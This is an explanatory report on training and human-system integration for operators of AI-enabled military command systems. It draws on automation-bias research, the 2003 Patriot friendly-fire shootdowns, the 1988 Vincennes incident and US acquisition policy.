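# Training, Qualification and Human-System Integration for Operators of AI-Enabled Command-and-Control Systems

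## Operators of AI-enabled command systems and what they must be able to do

An AI-enabled command-and-control system is software that uses artificial intelligence to help military commanders and their staffs understand a situation, plan, decide and direct forces. Armed forces use it to merge reports from many sensors, pick out possible targets and suggest which unit should act on them; the US military's Maven Smart System is one example. It is a decision-support system when a person may accept or reject its outputs. Operators, who include intelligence analysts and battle managers (who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight), work with these outputs during operations. Maintainers keep the system's data, models, software and connections current and working. An approving authority, either a commander or a commander's delegate, authorises the action that the system helped to prepare.

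People were asking what operators of automated systems must be able to do before AI existed. Psychologists and engineers developed most of the vocabulary for this question by studying pilots, power-station crews and chemical-plant operators whose work was being automated. Much of that vocabulary, but not all of it, fits a command post well.

### Command and control

An essay from Air University, the US Air Force's professional school, distinguishes command, the lawful authority to assign missions to subordinates, from control, the direction by which a commander conveys decisions and intent. Commanders do both through an arrangement of personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures, according to the official US definition in *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from NIST, the federal standards agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides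 command and control into five questions: who commands, what forces, when, where and how.

AI mostly affects how command decisions are made. According to the Congressional Research Service, Pentagon officials have argued that future conflicts may require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the existing process of analysing a situation and issuing orders takes days. They planned to pool data from every service's sensors, have algorithms identify targets, and have software recommend the best weapon for each. None of this changes who is responsible for the decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, recommends that military rules hold commanders responsible for the AI systems under them just as for human subordinates. Commanders may therefore be responsible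 for decisions when they have seen only the last few minutes of the work behind them.

### One truck, from sensor to assessment

An invented case shows where people are involved. Its staff roles come from the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025), a manual on choosing targets and matching a response to each.

A drone films a truck under trees beside a farm track behind the enemy's front line. It may be a mobile rocket launcher. The footage reaches a headquarters along with a radar track, an intercepted radio call and a satellite image from the day before. At this stage, maintainers do most of the work. They have to keep the links up, keep the sensors' clocks in agreement, and notice when a feed is replaying old data, which is harder to spot than a feed that has gone black. In the Marine headquarters, the chief of the centre that coordinates strikes and other effects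 is responsible for the connectivity of its command systems and for manning, training and equipping the sections under it.

Software then fuses the data by working out whether the truck, the radar track and the radio call are one object or three. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial product of this sort, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' transponders and social media. An analyst who uses a fused picture needs to be able to identify which sensor supports which claim, and to check whether two reports that seem to confirm each other both come from the same radio call.

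Next, a model flags the truck as a probable launcher. Vision models recognise objects in imagery, other models sift signals such as radar and intercepted calls, and language models write summaries and answer questions typed in plain English. Each kind goes wrong in different ways. For example, Wood and colleagues describe how a speech-analysis tool poorly trained in a local dialect may flag a harmless phrase as suspect. The operator has to know what kind of model produced the flag and what tends to cause its errors. The maintainer has to know which version is running and what conditions it was tested in because, as Persi Paoli and colleagues point out, a system fit for the desert may not perform as well in snow.

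The system now ranks the truck fourth on a list of sixty and proposes that a rocket battery fire on it within twenty minutes. Such a ranking depends on priorities that people set earlier. Marine staffs distinguish a high-value target, which the enemy needs for its mission, from a high-payoff target, whose loss would significantly help one's own plan, and the commander approves the list of high-payoff targets. If the commander changed the plan at noon and nobody updated the settings, the ranking is out of date, however good the model is. The operator at this step must know the current guidance well enough to notice the mismatch, and must be able to think of an option that the software did not list.

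Intelligence software that describes a scene and software that nominates targets give operators different kinds of help. Wood and colleagues grant that both may make exactly the same mistake, such as mislabeling a truck. But a nomination can let people hand over to software the choice of whom to kill, which is legally and morally the most serious part of the work. Even where people keep that choice, the way a screen frames a recommendation may incline them to accept it.

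Several people then review the proposal, more than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. In the Marine process, the intelligence section studies what the target does for the enemy and where it is vulnerable. Other staff estimate what a given munition would do to it. A mensuration analyst measures the exact coordinates, and a collateral damage analyst estimates the harm to people and property nearby. The standard method for that estimate does not cover effects that follow the detonation, such as a fuel fire spreading to the farm, so an analyst must trace those separately. A legal adviser checks the plan against the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own limits on when it may fire. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes similar roles and treats targeting as a command function that belongs to no single specialty.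 Team members must know one another's roles as well as their own, and the U.S. Marine Corps holds that they can gain this familiarity only through staff training.

Time pressure makes all of this harder. Deliberate targeting is planned days or weeks ahead, while dynamic targeting takes place within hours and deals with targets found too late to include in the plan, such as a launcher about to drive away. The same general standards of rigour apply to both, but staff may know less about a dynamic target when the strike takes place. A reviewer with little time must therefore be able to recognise what the shortened process has left out.

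Approval has two parts. A target validation authority confirms that the truck is a proper target, and a target engagement authority later approves the use of a particular weapon against it. In the Marine sequence, validation comes before the choice of weapon, but software that shows a target and its matching weapon on one screen could easily blur that order. Approving authorities cannot repeat the analysis, so their competence largely consists of asking which parts of the case the staff checked and which parts they took from the machine.

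After the strike, an assessor judges the damage to the target, the performance of the munition and any damage to other things, and decides whether to recommend another strike. The assessor needs the discipline to look for evidence that did not come from the original flag. With an AI-enabled system, the assessor should also record whether the truck was actually a launcher, because maintainers cannot tell from a log entry of "destroyed" whether the model was right.

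### What automation leaves for people to do

In 2000, human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that automation can take over any of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Earlier scales had described automation by a single level, from fully manual to fully automatic. With four stages, a designer can automate each to a different degree. For example, a command post might heavily automate sensing and data fusion, let software suggest the action, and leave the order to fire entirely to people.

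The division is useful for training because operators need a different skill for each stage that is automated. If software steers the drone's camera, an operator must keep track of where the camera has not looked. If it analyses the footage, operators must be able to test its conclusion. If it chooses the action, they must be able to produce an alternative, and if it also carries the action out, they must know how to stop it and how long they have to do so. In practice, the stages can overlap. The list of sixty targets is partly analysis and partly choice, and an operator who treats it as analysis alone may not notice that a choice has already been made.

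The human's remaining work is mostly supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated process and intervening when needed instead of performing the task directly. For example, a battle manager might watch software assign drones to search areas and override it when a drone strays toward friendly artillery. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants and flight decks that people in this field still cite, argued that supervising is often harder than performing the task directly, even though it looks easier.

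Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection. The main ones are watching for failures and taking over when they occur. People are bad at watching. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if the computer is used because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, then no person can check in real time that it is weighing them correctly. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether a decision looks acceptable.

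Taking over is also difficult, because it is usually needed when something has gone wrong and so calls for more skill than average from an operator whose skill has faded through lack of use. The operator also starts without a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

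Human-factors specialists now call much of what those early arrivals wanted "situation awareness", which means perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. An officer on watch who sees the truck's icon, understands that the crew is reloading, and expects the truck to leave within twenty minutes is doing all three. A commander woken by the staff to approve the strike has less situation awareness, with only an icon and a recommendation to go on.

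Parts of Bainbridge's argument about chemical plants do not apply to a headquarters. She worried about fine manual control, such as the timing needed to bring a process smoothly to a new level, and few people in a command post do anything like that. She also allowed that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of practice in thinking about the process, and a busy targeting cell may handle flags all day. But practice in judging flags does not maintain the ability to find a launcher from raw imagery or to run the fight by map and radio, which a staff needs when the system goes down. The system may well go down, since the Congressional Research Service reports that China and Russia have both built forces and strategies to disrupt American command systems. Bainbridge also suspected that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later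 generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, the analysts who learned to read imagery before the software arrived will retire, and their successors may lack that skill.

### Relying on the machine too much, too little and about right

In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley used the term misuse for overreliance that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. The more common term is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, the software does not mark a second launcher in the next field, and the watch officer never checks the footage, where it is visible. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong guidance,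 as when an analyst passes on the label "launcher" although the picture shows hay bales on a flatbed.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which an operator rejects the output of a machine that is reliable enough to use. For example, an analyst might mute the alerts after two false alarms and then miss a real launcher. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that poor interfaces and inadequate training can make both faults worse, so neither depends only on the operator's personality.

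Operators need calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Caution alone is not enough, because the reliability of a model's flags depends on how common the target is. Suppose a model catches 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary trucks. On a road network with 1,000 vehicles, only one of them a launcher, it will produce about ten false flags and usually one true one, so fewer than one flag in ten is right. At a depot where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, it will produce 475 true flags and 5 false ones, so 99 in 100 are right. The display may look the same in both places, so an operator can tell the cases apart only by knowing the model's error rates, which have to come from testers, and roughly how common launchers are in that area, which comes from knowing the battlefield.

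Better models do not remove the problem and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. They add that current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a wrong label shown with high confidence on a blurry truck is hard to notice.

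Telling operators to check everything is a poor solution. Bainbridge described a study in which operators performed worse with computer help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. She also did not favour planting artificial failures to keep people alert, because operators would then stop trusting the system. That objection seems weaker in an exercise than on a live watch, and analysts should probably encounter their first bad recommendation in an exercise.

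### What a person must learn and what an organisation must supply

Training builds practised skill, so an analyst who has separated fifty fused tracks can separate another under pressure. Education builds understanding that transfers to new situations, such as why a model's flags deserve less trust once the unit moves from desert to forest. A force needs to provide both, because operators can't rehearse failures that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme events should teach general strategies more than specific responses, and she found it ironic to drill operators in following instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. She was just as doubtful of theory alone, because people who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it and will not remember much.

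Qualification is a formal finding that a person has shown the competence a role requires. Competence means the knowledge, skill and experience to do a task to a stated standard under realistic conditions. A qualification may expire, and the organisation may withdraw it. Currency is recent practice. A battle manager who qualified two years ago and has worked in a personnel office since may still hold the certificate but is not current, which matters because, as Bainbridge explained, skills deteriorate when they are not used. With AI, more often than with aircraft or radars, an operator can practise every day and still fall out of date, because maintainers may install a new model with different weaknesses.

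Persi Paoli and colleagues want personnel to learn what the technology can and cannot do, and also to understand how it was evaluated, including the parameters testers used, the results, and the benchmarks. They also want personnel to work with AI systems in exercises under realistic conditions, including interference from an adversary.

Operators can only learn what someone makes available to them. A captain cannot weigh a system's flag against test results that the ministry never obtained from the supplier. The organisation has to produce or buy that evidence, govern the data, manage each system from design to retirement, rewrite its operating procedures, and provide simulators and the hours to use them. The hours may be the hardest part to defend in a budget, because a system that rarely fails gives its owners little visible reason to pay for training. Yet Bainbridge's last irony was that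 the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Human-system integration is the practice of designing equipment, staffing, training and procedures together so that people and machines perform safely as one system. Its practitioners would decide at the same time how many flags an hour the software may raise, how many analysts work each shift, how long each analyst has for a flag, and what analysts must demonstrate before they start work. If the software team sets the flag rate alone, that rate determines the staffing, the time per flag and the qualification standard, whether or not anyone has chosen them.

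## Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

Air-defence crews supervised automated systems long before command posts used AI, and the public records of two failures are unusually full. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Patriot and Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, handled radar tracks using rules written by engineers, not learned from data. This makes it easier to establish what the machine did and what the people did.

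Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each track (a moving object on the radar), and a small crew in a van supervises. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode the system holds fire until an operator authorises a shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews the Army's human-factors work on the system. It reports that US Patriot units made eleven engagements in the 2003 campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

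### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence. Its missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

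Hawley gives a much shorter decision time of less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, for instance if one starts when the track first appeared and the other when it was classified. The RAF board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, so its figure is probably more reliable. The difference matters for training because a crew with a minute can ask another unit what it sees, while ten seconds leaves time for little more than accepting or rejecting the system's classification.

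The board listed eight contributory factors. It found that the criteria Patriot's software used to identify anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the rules of engagement were too weak to stop a crew firing on a friendly aircraft in self-defence once the system had misclassified it.

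The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and it lacked the wider air picture that might have helped it recognise the Tornado. The board suspected that this isolation was also part of the reason the battery had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery could still query on the encrypted Mode 4, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a factor, but it is unclear how much they mattered, because a complete power failure would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too.

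The board found that the crew was fully trained. The Army had taught it to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training used generic threats and gave the crew little practice at recognising threats specific to Iraq or spotting false alarms. It also discouraged waiting, but the board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

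US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. Its investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is compatible with the RAF findings, because a crew that follows all its rules can still shoot down a friendly aircraft if the rules are poor.

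### The F/A-18

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), drawing on Central Command's summary, reports that one Patriot battery mistook Lieutenant Nathan White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which designated it as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles.

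Central Command did not explain what had fooled the operators, but Hawley (2017) offers an explanation in *Patriot Wars*, a memoir of 35 years' work on the system. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the ballistic missile.

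These accounts differ on whether anyone ordered a launch. Hawley had read inquiry documents and talked to people involved, but he was writing fourteen years later. If he is right, the safeguard that commanders added after the first shootdown helped to cause the second, because an order to get ready had become an order to fire without the person giving it realising. The agreement between the batteries may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, if a single source of interference caused both reports.

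The public record is also incomplete on other points. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the official summary gave no details. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Neither account gives a decision time for this crew.

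### How automation changed the crew's job

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory how his branch had reached the point where such incidents were almost inevitable. He was worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, led the work. His team read inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train, then published three reports. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) covered the effects of automation on air-defence operators. A 2006 report by Hawley and Mares covered system design, and *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) covered training. In a 2007 review, Hawley asked why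 two decades of human-factors work on Patriot had missed the problem.

Patriot was at first only a modest advance on Hawk, the system it replaced. Over 25 years, engineers added automation to deal with faster and more varied threats, and the crew's work gradually shifted from manual operation to supervisory control, but nobody redesigned the job to match. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation". The designers expected operators to handle whatever the system could not, but paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Bainbridge had described the same pattern in industrial plants in 1983, a year before the Army fielded Patriot.

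A series of operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully fix this, and the finding did not get into training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate and never tested whether they could. When human-factors assessors noticed problems, others usually dismissed them as isolated training issues to fix later, and Hawley reports that most were never fixed. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 increased confidence in the system. Soon after the invasion, the Army acknowledged in a briefing that Patriot control officers had trained for twelve years mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

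The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills", and Hawley and colleagues explain why drills prepared crews poorly. Crews learned to fight an air battle in much the same way they learned to set up the equipment. Setup steps follow a set order, and an examiner can time them and count the errors, but the right next step in an air battle depends on what the track turns out to be, and several different sequences may end well. A trainee could pass every task and still be what Hawley and colleagues call "clueless" about the battle as a whole. Good drill scores also persuaded crews and commanders that they were ready.

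### What Hawley and colleagues prescribed

The 2006 training report recommends starting with an analysis of what the crew's job demands in current conditions, instead of updating an old task list, and building scenarios from that analysis. Each scenario should call for a particular skill, and trainees should practice that skill in several scenarios, with a master performer who tells them immediately why a decision was good or bad. The report describes much of the practice in Patriot units as closer to free play, in which crews ran through a scenario without close supervision or useful feedback. It also objects to fixed-length courses, because people learn at different speeds and some will finish below standard.

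They wanted crews to learn how reliable the system is in different situations, why it fails, and which circumstances make failure more likely, so that crews can trust it in some contexts and check it in others. They were not sure that even well-prepared operators could trust the system this selectively in real time, and called for more research. Teaching crews about the system's reliability also requires testers to push it past its limits and report honestly what they find.

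The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had recommended adding "unbriefed surprises" to Patriot training. Hawley and colleagues agreed, but warned that if instructors just insert the events of 2003 into the scenarios, those events become routine and crews only learn to recognise two old accidents. Trainees have to treat each anomaly as one example of a larger class. Hawley and colleagues also left open whether beginners should first learn on a less automated system, since software that filters information may keep them from ever learning which cues matter.

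The recommendation that would have demanded the most from the Army was longer training. A US officer with no Patriot experience could qualify as a tactical control officer, who supervises engagements from the van, in about eight months, including as little as four months on the job. An enlisted assistant needed about nine months, and more than half of the formal course dealt with maintenance. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months, interspersed with service in a unit, and afterwards had to pass periodic practical exams or come off alert duty. American air traffic controllers for en-route flights took 28 to 40 months. The paper also cites an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. It does not claim that the Israeli or air traffic control figures give the right length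 for the Army's course. It compares preparation times but not error rates, so the figures support re-examining the course more than they support any particular number of months.

Besides giving advice on training, the laboratory told Vane to re-examine what the automation did, what the operators did, and how the command posts related to each other, so that soldiers would make the firing decisions in practice as well as on paper. To help crews work as teams, the report also recommends courses similar to civil aviation's crew resource management training, which teaches crews to use all the people, information and equipment available to them.

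### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, made the quickest change. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from the Air Force controlling authority. Hawley notes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request approval. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

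The Army then revised the software and tried out a battalion-level fire coordination centre, similar to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. It had accepted that two people in a van were no longer enough to run engagements. The unit preparing for an operational test in 2006 completed its training events but did not reach its performance goals. During the test, shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were, in Hawley's words, "still all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software to units mostly did not address the human-performance problems.

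By 2017, Hawley reported real improvements. The Army had accepted that the system is sometimes wrong and had added oversight of firing decisions. Trainees practised on incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query the system about its classifications. But courses were not substantially longer, most changes were additions to old curricula, and personnel rules still moved people out of crews before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

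Hawley had also become more doubtful about the approach. In 2006 he and his colleagues wrote as though a better-trained crew could supervise Patriot properly. In 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for a near-autonomous system, and thought it was in many respects unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex one reliably. He still wanted expert crews who practise on hard cases. He also wanted users to build trust gradually from experience, and developers to stop treating requirements, testing and fielding as a one-way sequence. If his later view is right, longer courses would reduce errors, but not to a safe level.

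### What Aegis displayed on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and flew toward the ship. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes an endorsement by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who compared what the sensors recorded with what the crew reported. The flight lasted about seven minutes, and the captain had less than five to decide whether to fire.

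Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. The chairman wrote that it "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that people still had to make that judgement. The system collected accurate data on the track, including a Mode III transponder signal. Airliners transmit Mode III, but military aircraft can too, so the signal did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner.

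Shortly after take-off, a watchstander also picked up a Mode II signal, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The airliner was not transmitting Mode II. The operator had pointed the identification equipment at the area around the airfield, and its range setting did not follow a moving aircraft unless someone adjusted it by hand. The chairman thought the equipment might have detected a different aircraft, and Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* states that the signal came from a plane on the ground. A sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable spanned two time zones and the Airbus was late. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

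The second error concerned altitude. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending, as an attacker might. It was actually above 13,000 feet and had been climbing. Three other watchstanders shared the coordinator's belief, though perhaps not independently. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, the captain decided to fire. The investigators could not reconcile the reports with the recorded data. A later explanation, from Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* (a weak source), is that the computer had given the airliner's original track number to a US Navy jet that was descending, so the crew answered the captain's question about the wrong aircraft. If that is true, the fault lay at least partly in how the system managed track numbers.

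According to the official record, Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly but did not identify it, so the crew had no correct identification to reject. While under fire, the crew attached a stray signal to the aircraft and misreported its altitude. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, nevertheless states that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft. Kahn and colleagues repeat this and add that the crew rejected the correct output, which they treat as a case of algorithm aversion. The chairman's remedies fit the crew's errors better than they fit algorithm aversion. He recommended further work on the displays, including a way to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and wanted a senior watch officer to confirm or correct important reports before they affected a decision to fire.

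The chairman argued that the errors probably did not change the outcome. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the ship would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the aircraft was close, approaching, and silent when challenged. His view deserves some caution because he was defending the conduct of US forces and put the main blame on Iran. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, another US ship nearby, the USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. The Sides' crew may have done better because their ship was not one of the two fighting the gunboats.

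### Two services, two ways to organise a crew

CSET compares Patriot and Aegis because both can leave identification to people, identify tracks themselves, recommend targets, or fire without human input. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, and they could do so manually even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy also warned sailors that IFF equipment might malfunction. CSET concludes that the Army biased its crews toward the system, while the Navy biased its own toward human judgement.

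The contrast seems fair as a description of doctrine, but the evidence behind it is uneven. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it does not show how that crew trained. It also instructed sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and had no correct IFF reply, which is close to what the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. Some of the apparent difference in culture may also come from the systems' controls. Aegis operators can switch on separate sets of rules for IFF queries, identification and engagement, whereas Patriot's automatic mode, as Hawley describes it, was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

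The Navy's approach has not prevented further mistakes. Crews used to judging for themselves still need reliable information. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Investigators attributed the shootdown to misidentification under pressure and to degraded data links and identification. The ship's identification systems broke down eleven times a day on average, according to one account in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

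### Did poor training cause the shootdowns?

There is good evidence that training contributed to the error. The RAF board found that crews had learned to fire early, had practised little on false alarms, and would probably have avoided the error by waiting. Such training could plausibly have led to the error, and the Army's own board was just as critical of it.

The evidence does not show that better training would have prevented the shootdowns. The investigators studied only crews that had failed. Crews with the same training also engaged real ballistic missiles nine times, and the often-quoted rate of 18 per cent leaves out every friendly aircraft that Patriot crews tracked and let pass. No crew with different training faced the same false track. The years afterwards do not provide a test either, because the Air Force had taken away the crews' authority to fire, which alone could explain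 why Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war. The errors in the 2006 test could reflect training that was still poor, but flawed software could also have caused them.

The evidence is firmer for some of the other causes. The RAF board concluded that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification, and tighter criteria might have prevented it regardless of what the crew believed. For the F/A-18, on Hawley's account, a display that warned "ready means fire" might have helped as much as another month of instruction. To measure the effect of training itself, researchers would have to test crews with different training on the same false tracks in a simulator. Controlled experiments on automation bias, such as the one with West Point cadets, come closer to that design but use much simpler tasks.

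### From written rules to learned models

Much of this applies directly to AI-enabled command systems, whose operators are also supervisors. They can still forget which mode the software is in or lose the link that would have revealed an error. They also need practice on false alarms.

Patriot's classification criteria were explicit, so the RAF board could examine them, judge them too broad and say what they should have reflected. A neural network that labels vehicles in drone footage has no explicit criteria to examine, which makes it harder to repair. Its developers can measure where it fails and retrain it, but they usually cannot trace a given mistake to a rule, and retraining may cause errors elsewhere. This also makes it harder to follow Hawley and colleagues' recommendation that operators learn the mechanisms behind unreliable performance. Operators of a learned model may have to rely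 on error rates for particular conditions instead.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on AI weapons from an American advocacy group, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems and "not operator problems", and that the conditions for oversight are largely set once a system is fielded. The Patriot record supports the first claim, since no crew could have rewritten the classification criteria. The second is too strong, because commanders changed launcher settings, firing authority and procedures after Patriot was in the field, in some cases within days, and one of those changes may have led to a pilot's death. Staffs will improvise with learned systems in the same way, and crews will need to practise each new arrangement before they depend on it.

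The time available also differs, since Patriot crews had a minute at most, while a staff using AI to nominate targets may have hours and could use them to consult other sources. The Army's 31-month and 28-month comparisons come from jobs built around live air traffic, so they are a poor guide to how long a targeting analyst should train. An analyst's course would need its own job analysis, which Hawley and colleagues told the Army to do first.

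## Human-system integration in the procurement of command systems

Human-system integration also starts with a job analysis, which is best done before anyone signs a contract. By the time a crew receives a system, the buyer and supplier have usually settled its displays, alert rate and number of operator seats. Training is then the main thing the unit can still change, which helps explain why design faults so often become training problems, as they did on Patriot.

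The main US rule is DoD Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition*, dated 1 April 2022. It requires the programme manager (the official in charge of a purchase) to plan for the people in the system from early in the acquisition, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guidance, *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*. In early September 2026, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, listed the instruction as current, with no amendments.

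In January 2026 the US Department of Defense replaced JCIDS, its process for deciding what new systems must be able to do, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Under the JCIDS manual, planners had to identify and address human-system integration, part of which was tied to force protection, one of the key requirements for a new system (Department of Defense, 2023). Suppliers build to the written requirements, so a programme manager who plans carefully for operators may still receive the wrong system if the people writing requirements under the new process leave operators out.

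### Seven domains that affect each other

The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page lists seven domains. The questions in the right-hand column are invented examples for software that nominates targets.

| Domain | What it covers | A question for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors engineering | Fitting equipment and displays to what people can perceive, remember and do | Can a reviewer see how old an image is without opening another window? |
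| Manpower | How many people the system needs | How many reviewers must each shift have? |
| Personnel | The aptitudes and experience those people need | Can the force find enough analysts who can read radar imagery? |
| Training | The instruction and practice that bring them up to standard | How much practice do they need with nominations that are wrong? |
| Safety and occupational health | Hazards that injure people or make them ill | How many night shifts in a row can a reviewer work? |
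| Force protection and survivability | Protecting people from attack | Does the command post's radio traffic reveal where it is? |
| Habitability | Living and working conditions | Is there enough light to read a printed list? |

The last question may look trivial, but poor light was part of the reason the Vincennes crew missed Flight 655 in the airline schedule.

The department describes the domains as interdependent, and saving money or effort in one often creates expense or work in another. If a red outline means "hostile" on one screen and "unconfirmed" on the next, a designer could fix the inconsistency once. Otherwise, instructors have to teach the difference to every new analyst for as long as the system is in service, and a tired analyst may still confuse the two meanings. Cutting staff has a similar effect. If one person takes over work that an imagery analyst and a signals analyst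 used to share, that person needs both skills, so fewer people are eligible and the course gets longer. At some point, no course the force can afford will produce enough qualified people.

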